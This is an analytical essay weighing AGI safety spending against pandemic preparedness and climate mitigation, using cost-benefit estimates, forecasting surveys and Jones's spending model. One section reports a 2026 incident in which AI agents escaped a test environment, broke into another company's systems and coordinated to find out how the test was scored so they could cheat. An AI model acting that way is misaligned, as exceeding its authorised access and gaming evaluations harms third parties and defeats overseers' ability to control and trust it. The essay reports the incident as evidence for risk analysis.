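Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in the full study of the same name, propose a programme to build vaccine factories and stock their supplies, which would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. If governments spread the first sum over ten years, they would pay $11 billion a year, and the programme would pay for itself if it prevented about 5% of the expected loss of $237 billion a year. With the longer interval of 209 years, the expected loss falls to $67 billion a year and the programme would have to prevent about a sixth of it.

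Both versions leave out the deaths, the future wages that pupils lost when schools closed (over $10 trillion) and the greater damage from worse pandemics. Even so, they quantify the reply's second premise. A government needs only good reason to expect that the benefit of preparing will exceed a fairly low threshold, even if it doesn't know how large the benefit will be.

Glennerster and colleagues made a fuller calculation, using the frequencies from Marani and colleagues and including deaths and lost schooling. They estimate that future pandemics will cost over $700 billion a year, equivalent to a single loss of nearly $18 trillion today. Their proposed programme could vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing, whereas the world took more than two years to produce enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone who wanted it. They put the net gain at more than $500 billion.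 That is about 3% of the expected loss, so the programme would be worth far more than it costs even though most of the harm would remain. These estimates come from a model, however, and spare vaccine factories help only if researchers find a vaccine.

Vaccine makers have too little incentive to build capacity for future pandemics themselves, as Glennerster, Che and colleagues explain in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. Governments may also be reluctant, because the chance of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 in any ten years is only about 16%, so a government that paid for a decade of preparation would probably have no benefit to show voters.

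### Whether better-prepared countries lost fewer people

If preparation works, countries with high GHS scores should have had fewer deaths from COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky et al., 2020) compared countries' scores with their deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths (a correlation of 0.31). After adjustment for other differences between countries, the score no longer predicted deaths in either direction, while each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. Scores also did little to explain how soon countries found their first case, which depended mainly on travel from China.

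One reason to distrust the early results is that rich countries have high preparedness scores but also older populations, which are more vulnerable to COVID-19. Another is that many countries failed to record most of their COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that official counts captured 75% of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Two countries with the same true death rate could therefore report rates that differed eightfold.

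Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and divided each country's figure by the deaths it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. The correlation between score and mortality was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. In the 2024 study, a 10% higher score was associated with 15.7% fewer deaths in the first 100 days after a country's first case and 10.3% fewer over 300 days, though the margin of error for the 300-day figure just reached zero.

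Results also depended on the date of the study. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that, across major European Union countries and Britain, the correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

The later studies still don't prove that preparation saved lives. The 2023 result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. They argue that those estimates rely too much on official counts, but the result then depends on one institute's model. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

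In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths. High preparedness scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly disappeared when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. They concluded that the scores largely reflect wealth and strong institutions. Dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so preparation may still have helped somewhat. But there is a similar hint in the 2023 study, where mortality had a correlation of −0.60 with government effectiveness and almost zero with emergency response operations.

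American states offer another test because they share a national government. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found that states with higher scores on two other indices reported more deaths early in 2020. Later that year, higher scores on one of the indices were temporarily linked to lower excess mortality.

Capable countries therefore probably lost fewer people, but it is much less certain that their preparedness programmes were the reason. These studies also measured countries' capacities rather than their spending, so a donor can't use them to estimate what another dollar would achieve.

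### Research that succeeded and plans that failed

Research on coronaviruses has a clearer record. After the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS, a related disease, in 2012, scientists working on vaccines identified the spike, the protein that these viruses use to enter cells, as the best target for the immune system. They also learned to hold it in the right shape by changing two of its building blocks. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine designers could make the same change to its spike within days. The first trial in people began in March, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The head of an international federation of drug companies told KBIA, an American public radio station, that early access to the genome was one reason for this speed.

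Nobody could have promised the funders of that research such a result. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, a paper written in spring 2020, noted that there was still no vaccine for SARS or MERS and expressed little optimism about one for COVID-19. Anyone who had judged the research in 2019 by the vaccines it had produced would have called it a failure, but it proved useful because another coronavirus arrived.

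Like German solar power, the vaccine research was an uncertain investment that turned out well. But people also chose it as an example after it had succeeded, so it provides little evidence of how often such research succeeds. The benefit would have been larger if manufacturers could have made the vaccine faster. Governments had neglected spare factories, which were the more predictable investment.

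The focus on influenza turned out worse. Fan and colleagues had concluded that preparation should concentrate most on influenza, which models suggested would cause most pandemic deaths. Many governments had planned on the same assumption, but drugs and vaccines for influenza do nothing against a coronavirus. The advice was reasonable on the evidence, and influenza may yet cause the next pandemic. Still, people prepared for the wrong virus despite having centuries of records, which AGI safety researchers lack.

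### Preparing since COVID-19

WHO's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it has not taken effect. To reach a deal, they postponed the most contentious part, an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed by studying them. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* explains that countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex. They missed a deadline in May 2026, and another round of talks ended in November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

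KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute: wealthy countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to data on new pathogens, while poorer countries want a guaranteed share of any products before they hand over data. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought several times as much COVID-19 vaccine as they needed. The United States no longer takes part in the negotiations in the same way because it says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty.

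WHO and the World Bank have set up the Pandemic Fund to strengthen national preparations, but at a United Nations meeting in September 2026 countries were still calling for more sustained and equitable investment.

These obstacles are mainly political. Scientists know that sharing a genome early speeds up vaccine development, and governments have recently seen the harm that delay causes. As with climate mitigation, this knowledge has not been enough to overcome the obstacles.

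### Where the comparison with AGI holds and fails

| | Pandemics | AGI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds of epidemics since 1600 | None |
| Countermeasures | Vaccines, drugs, testing and isolation | Methods that reduce particular failures in present systems |
| Chances to learn | Repeated outbreaks | Tests and smaller failures, but perhaps no recovery from a catastrophe |
| Cost of delay | More than two years without enough COVID-19 vaccine | Safety methods may come too late |
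| Cost of preparing | About $11 billion a year for vaccine capacity | $1.85 billion expected from the main philanthropic funders in 2026 |
| Possible harm from preparing | An accident in research on dangerous pathogens | Faster development of dangerous systems |

The lesson from pandemics about delay applies well to AGI safety. Factories take years to build and research takes years to mature, so a government that waits for the danger to appear will have few options left. Preparing can also cost little compared with the loss, although for AGI this depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

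Whether spending on AGI safety is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world income. If its annual probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and spending $1.85 billion is worthwhile if it prevents about 2% of that loss. If the probability is 0.001%, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the same spending would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely. People can use past outbreaks to choose between such probabilities for pandemics, at least roughly, but they have to rely on judgement for AGI. The economist Charles Jones faces the same difficulty when he uses spending on COVID-19 as a yardstick for AI risk.

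Pandemic preparedness and AGI safety differ even more in the share of the loss that spending would prevent. A government has good reason to think faster vaccination would meet the 5% threshold, because vaccines have worked against many diseases. An AGI safety donor has no comparable experience to draw on, and the work could even increase the loss if it speeds up AGI development.

A defender of AGI safety can answer that engineered pandemics are a better comparison than ordinary outbreaks. The records Marani and colleagues used contain nothing like an engineered pathogen, and someone who designed one could choose features that defeat existing vaccines. Yet it seems sensible to prepare for such an attack with measures that don't depend on the exact pathogen, such as protective equipment, spare vaccine factories and monitoring for unfamiliar diseases. If people can reasonably prepare without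 a base rate, the lack of one can't be a decisive objection to AGI safety work.

That answer is a good reply to anyone who insists on a base rate, but it does less to solve the problem of countermeasures. A new virus would still have to spread between people, so isolation would probably slow it, and scientists could start on a vaccine once they had its genome. AGI safety researchers have some general precautions too, such as restricting what an AI system can access, but nobody has tried them on a system more capable than people. Engineered pandemics resemble AGI more closely than natural ones do, but they provide less evidence about which preparations work.

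Pandemic preparedness shows that a risk's low probability is not enough reason to do nothing about it. But it isn't evidence that a particular AI safety project works, just as the success of flood defences isn't evidence that a particular vaccine works.

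## Judging small and disputed probabilities

The reply to the climate argument treats an AGI catastrophe as an improbable event, like a severe pandemic, but some people who build AI think it is fairly likely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some experienced forecasters put the chance of even a lesser catastrophe by 2050 below 1%. A donor has to decide how much weight to give these estimates, and what to do if the probability is small.

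### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, according to its *FAQ*. The best-known survey question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline. It also covers more than extinction, so a researcher who answers 10% could be thinking of a future in which people survive but lose control of what happens to them.

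The 2023 round covered 2,778 researchers (AI Impacts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Among the 1,321 who answered this wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. From this spread, the commentator Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

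Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the latest round of the AI Impacts survey replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate the field's concern. The results could also understate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, and AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, who now publish less. The choice of respondents can change the answer greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the question before the event began.

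The wording of survey questions also matters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critic of the 2023 round objected that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Portfolio mentions another study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The two results are compatible, since a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

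Surveys also cover very different events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance of disaster within five years, based on the 272 experts in Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But "disaster" here meant that AI would either gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, and an AI system could meet the first condition without hurting anyone.

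### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also compares specialists with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate on questions that resolve within a few years.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI alone. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the specialists' medians as 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, against 2.1% and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

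The institute repeated the question about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, and in September it published forecasts from four leading AI models. All the figures in the table are medians.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Specialists, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
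| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The human figures for 2026 appear in Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The specialists' estimate of the risk by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters' estimate in 2022 and about twice it in 2026. The institute recruited a different group of specialists the second time, so this change does not show that specialists became less worried.

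Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median specialist gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters who expected fewer deaths often thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose precautions in time.

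*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a discussion the institute organised among 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. A donor who can't tell which group is right should weigh both estimates rather than simply pick the lower one. Even a donor who gives the sceptics' estimate 90% of the weight gets a probability of about 2%, nearly all of it from the 10% weight on the worried group's estimate.

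The AI models' forecasts are a new kind of evidence, and their reliability is hard to judge. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's general test in July. The models' estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that researchers do not yet know how far this skill declines on more unusual questions. The models were also trained on what people write about AI risk, so their forecasts are not independent of the human ones.

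An AI catastrophe is therefore unlikely on most of these estimates, but its probability is not tiny. A 5% chance by 2100 averages about 0.07% a year. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, the expected loss is about $70 billion a year. Safety spending of $1.85 billion would then be worthwhile if it prevented just under 3% of that loss. With the superforecasters' estimate of 2.4%, the expected loss is smaller, and the same spending would have to prevent just under 6% of it. The disagreement between the two groups matters less to a funder than whether safety work prevents any loss at all.

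### Why these estimates are weaker than base rates

Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no base rate to start from, and they can't learn much by waiting. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by giving each prediction an objective measure and a deadline. This method works badly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true.

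A decade without a catastrophe would also provide little evidence about which forecasts are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance that no catastrophe occurs, and the second gives 99%. If none occurs, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the second only 1.1 times as much as the first.

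Forecasters have records on other questions, and superforecasters' records are better than most. But those records come mainly from events such as elections, where people know roughly how often similar things happen. Specialists know more about AI, though some chose the field because they were already worried about it, and others earn their living from its success. Hinton, a leading AI researcher, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

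Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median specialist answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If such events turn out to be much more or less common than forecasters expect, people will have some reason to revise their estimates for larger disasters. They would still have to guess how often a disaster that kills 50 people could instead have killed hundreds of millions.

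A low forecast may also depend on precautions that nobody has taken yet. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will restrict the technology. Their estimates then depend on a response to the danger, so citing them as a reason not to respond would be circular. Forecasts of flood damage raise the same problem if the forecaster assumes the town will build a sea wall.

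### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, and other developers later disclosed similar incidents.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on the incident in August after OpenAI invited it and another group to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

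This is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue an assigned goal by means their developer never authorised, that they can work together in large numbers, and that a leading company can fail to notice while it is happening. People used to debate these points in theory. Each would probably play a part in a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI.

The incident is much weaker evidence about the other parts of such a catastrophe. The agents were working toward a better test score, and nobody has reported that they tried to hurt people. They did not show that they could kill on a large scale or keep operating once people tried to stop them. OpenAI contained them, and the damage was far below even the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a major harm event.

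How much the incident should change an estimate depends on how surprising it would have been in a safe world. Someone who starts with a 2% estimate of catastrophe should raise it to nearly 6% if such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. But careless testing of capable agents might produce incidents in both kinds of world. If the incident is only 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the estimate should rise to only about 2.4%.

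The human forecasts in the table predate the incident, and AI Impacts had finished its latest survey more than a year earlier. What companies and governments do next will also be informative. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development. Their statements give some support to forecasters who expect warnings to produce precautions, and an actual slowdown at the companies would give more.

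### Extreme warming

Climate change also has extreme outcomes whose probabilities are uncertain. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that very unlikely levels of warming could dominate the expected damage. His argument depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the harm gets worse. If, for example, each outcome were ten times less likely than the one before but did a hundred times as much harm, it would add ten times as much to the expected damage.

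| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 10% | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Severe | 1% | 1,000 units | 10 units |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 100,000 units | 100 units |

If the pattern continues, the expected harm grows without limit, and nearly all of it comes from outcomes that nobody has seen. Weitzman thought climate change might resemble this because scientists could not rule out very high warming from a given rise in greenhouse gases, and because economists usually assume that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. He argued that economists should distrust a cost-benefit analysis whose result depends on how it treats the extremes, but he did not conclude that the world should spend everything on cutting emissions.

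William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the result holds only if the probabilities fall slowly enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected harm is finite and ordinary analysis works. Nordhaus also thought the second condition was unreasonable, since it implies that people should spend almost any amount to remove a minute chance of a deadly asteroid. The first condition looks less plausible than it did in 2009, because the IPCC concluded in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming.

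Scientists know much less about what a given amount of warming would do to societies. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers have neglected outcomes such as worldwide collapse, and that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its probability deserves. Its authors were especially concerned that famine, extreme weather, war and disease could make one another worse. They called for research on these dangers but did not estimate the probability of collapse.

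Estimates of the catastrophic risk from climate change vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI. 80,000 Hours has put climate change's total contribution to existential risk, including indirect effects such as war, at about 1 in 10,000. At the other extreme, the writer Mark Lynas has suggested that 3°C of warming, slightly more than the roughly 2.8°C that current policies lead to, would bring a 30% to 40% chance that global civilisation collapses.

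A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if people never recover, so estimating the existential risk from warming means guessing both how likely a collapse is and how likely it is to be permanent. If the world has a 50% chance of reaching 3°C of warming and a 30% chance of collapsing if it does, the chance of collapse is 15%. The existential risk is then 7.5% if half of such collapses would be permanent, and 0.15% if one in a hundred would be.

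Lynas's figure seems far too high. Many economic studies find that even 4°C of warming would leave people in 2100 much richer than today, though somewhat poorer than they would otherwise have been. But those studies mostly leave out war and mass migration, so they can't rule out a collapse. Very low estimates of the risk of climate catastrophe also rest on judgement, so anyone who rejects forecasts of AI catastrophe for that reason should be equally wary of them.

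Still, warming is easier to judge in some ways. It happens over decades, scientists can observe it, and the same action that prevents moderate damage also prevents extreme damage. A donor can know that cutting emissions makes a collapse less likely without knowing how likely a collapse is.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The expected value rule gives weight to every outcome, however improbable. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows how this can go wrong. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, until he claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which he values more than the wallet, so he hands it over.

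Something has clearly gone wrong, but it is hard to say what. One answer is that the expected value rule is right but Pascal's probabilities are wrong. If a person's promises become less believable quickly enough as they grow, larger promises do not raise the expected gain. This helps against muggers, but it is difficult to justify a rule that makes every vast claim unlikely enough to offset its size.

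In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes that people treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, no matter how much is at stake. He argues that a person who always maximises expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death by taking gambles that almost never succeed. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring chances below about 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. Monton thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds, and his own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

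Any such line makes decisions depend on how a person divides up a risk. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening this year has only about a 1 in 36,000 chance of happening tomorrow. Someone who used Buffon's line to decide each morning whether to prepare would never prepare, even though the disaster would probably happen within a lifetime. A person can avoid this by adding related risks together before applying the line, but then has to decide which risks are related.

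Hayden Wilkinson defends counting small probabilities in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments starts with a donor who can save one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving a thousand lives seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a million seems better still. The donor can continue in steps, each of which reduces the probability by 1% of its current value and greatly increases the number of lives. After about 1,375 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.

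A donor who accepts every step should prefer that final gamble to saving one person for certain. To avoid this conclusion, the donor must either hold that at some step a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives is worse, or accept that option C can be better than B, and B better than A, without C being better than A. Wilkinson finds these alternatives harder to accept than the gamble.

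But his view would require the donor to let real people die for the sake of an almost hopeless chance if the stakes were large enough. In practice, whoever described the largest possible benefit could claim the whole budget, even with no evidence that the project would work. Both views have bad consequences, and a donor has to choose which to accept.

### The chance that one contribution matters

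The mugging objection, often raised in discussions of AGI safety, rests on a confusion between the chance that a catastrophe happens and the chance that a particular contribution prevents it. A 5% chance of catastrophe is far higher than the chance that the mugger keeps his promise, and people routinely insure their homes against much less likely fires. But a single donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe can still be tiny.

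In the earlier invented AI safety example, an extra $1 million raised the chance of a solution by about 1 in 23,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% and a solution would eliminate it, that money has about a 1 in 460,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A gift of $10,000 has about a 1 in 46 million chance. Buffon would tell the donor to ignore a chance this small, but Monton would count it, since even a single dollar's chance of about 1 in 460 billion is well above his line.

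The earlier $10,000 climate gift prevented an expected 200 tonnes of emissions. Using the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne, that would reduce warming by less than a ten-billionth of a degree. This change is undetectable but nearly certain, whereas the AI gift has a tiny chance of making a huge difference. Someone who dislikes long odds has a reason to prefer the climate gift.

Climate donations can also depend on small probabilities, which weakens the contrast. Some climate damage happens when conditions cross a threshold, such as the water level at which a flood defence fails. The donor's 200 tonnes have only a minute chance of deciding whether that happens, and the social cost of carbon includes such damage by averaging over those chances. If the donor instead gives to a campaign for a new climate law, the gift will probably make no difference to the vote. The objection to long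 odds therefore favours projects that cut emissions directly, and it counts against climate advocacy as well as AGI safety.

A large funder has a much greater chance of making a difference. In the same invented example, the next $1 billion raises the chance of a solution by about 3 percentage points, which amounts to about a 1 in 670 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That sum could come from one government or from 100,000 donors giving $10,000 each. If every one of those donors dismissed a chance of 1 in 46 million, together they would give up the 1 in 670 chance, which few people would call negligible. The earlier problem of dividing up risks arises here too, with the division made across people instead of days.

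Donors still need evidence. A gift with a 1 in 46 million chance of preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile only if it doesn't have an equally large chance of causing one. At such small probabilities, a slight error in estimating how likely the work is to speed up dangerous development could reverse the conclusion.

### Aversion to unknown odds

People often dislike not knowing the odds, separately from any dislike of risk. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Most people choose the first urn when offered a prize for drawing a red ball, and also when offered the same prize for a black one.

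No set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn for both colors should think the second has less than a 50% chance of giving red and less than a 50% chance of giving black. But the ball must be one or the other, so the two chances have to add up to 100%. Some economists see these choices as a mistake, while Ellsberg thought reasonable people might stand by them.

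Whether aversion to unknown odds favours climate mitigation over AGI safety depends on what is unknown. It seems to favour mitigation because the odds there appear better known. The two invented cases below involve a cautious funder who plans for the worst probability that seems plausible.

In the first case, the funder knows that safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, but that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. If it is 20%, the work would lower it by 2 percentage points. A cautious funder who assumes 20% would therefore value the work roughly twice as much as one who uses the middle of the range and expects a reduction of only about 1 point.

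In the second case, the chance of catastrophe is known to be 10.5%, but the work could remove between none and a fifth of that risk. A funder who used the middle of that range would again expect a reduction of about 1 percentage point. The cautious funder assumes the work achieves nothing and refuses to pay for it.

AGI safety involves both kinds of ignorance, so a donor following the strictest form of caution would reject it. However great the danger might be, the worst plausible result of the work is that it does no good, or even some harm. A donor who applied this rule consistently would also reject most climate advocacy, whose effect Ackva and colleagues consider uncertain by a factor of thousands, and would be left with projects such as sealing methane leaks. The rule would probably also have ruled out coronavirus vaccine research before 2020.

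A donor with a milder aversion to unknown odds gives bad possibilities some extra weight but does not plan only for the worst. Such a donor favours well-measured climate projects if they mainly want to be confident of having helped, but may favour AGI safety if they mainly want the world to avoid disaster. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* that these aims can conflict. If many donors each choose the safer option for their own contribution, together they may produce an outcome that all of them consider worse.

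## Putting both options on one scale

A climate grant can prevent tonnes of emissions, while an AGI safety grant can at best make a catastrophe slightly less likely. To rank them, a donor needs a common unit, such as dollars. The social cost of carbon converts tonnes of emissions into dollars, and the value of a statistical life can do the same for a risk of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of a statistical life to put the risk from AI into dollars.

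### From a risk of death to a sum of money

Jones begins by comparing AI risk with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI researchers think the risk from AI is at least that large, so spending a similar amount to reduce it might be reasonable. Jones gives this comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up.

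His second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies set at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). If that risk falls within the next two decades, people should be willing to give up roughly 5% of GDP a year to remove it. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so a government also has to know how much of the risk its money would remove.

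In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, Chevalier (2025) questions whether people value survival in this way. The $10 million figure comes from decisions about things like car and aircraft safety, where the people who pay are mostly the people protected. If AI could kill everyone, a country that pays for safety protects the whole world at its own expense, so other countries may choose not to contribute. Jones also has to assume that human extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

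Chevalier tests this against spending on asteroids. She generously puts the cost of American planetary defence at $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk of a devastating impact, reducing it by about 12 in a million over ten years. Dividing the cost by the expected number of American lives saved gives about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years from now. Chevalier notes that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, so the low figure does not prove that they care less about extinction.

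### Jones's model

Jones then asks how much a society should spend if safety work gets less effective as spending grows. His formula for the remaining risk can be written as:

> remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^g]

- **δ₀** is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, which is 1% at baseline.
- **φ** is the share of that risk that any amount of money could remove, which is 50% at baseline.
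- **ξ** is the share of the removable risk that disappears when society spends a full year's GDP, also 50% at baseline.
- **g** is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

At baseline, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5%.

In Jones's model, the danger arrives once, after ten years. Until then, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety and how much to consume. Each extra dollar spent on safety is a bigger sacrifice than the last because it leaves them with less to consume. They should therefore stop when the next dollar would be worth as much in consumption as in safety. At first, Jones counts only the lives of people alive now.

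The baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also changed one input at a time:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |

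Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

### Tractability in the model

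The objection that AGI safety is intractable means that φ or ξ is low. If researchers can't solve the core of the problem at any price, φ is low. If they could solve it but progress is very expensive, ξ is low. Jones acknowledges that a low value of either could make spending pointless. In his approximate version of the model, cutting either to a fifth of its baseline value reduces the optimal spending to zero.

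Jones assumed both values because he had no data from which to measure them. An even spread between 0 and 1 is a more optimistic assumption than it may appear. On average, it lets money remove half of the risk, and it gives φ only a 1% chance of being below 0.01. Someone who thought φ was as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1 would give far more weight to the possibility that spending fails.

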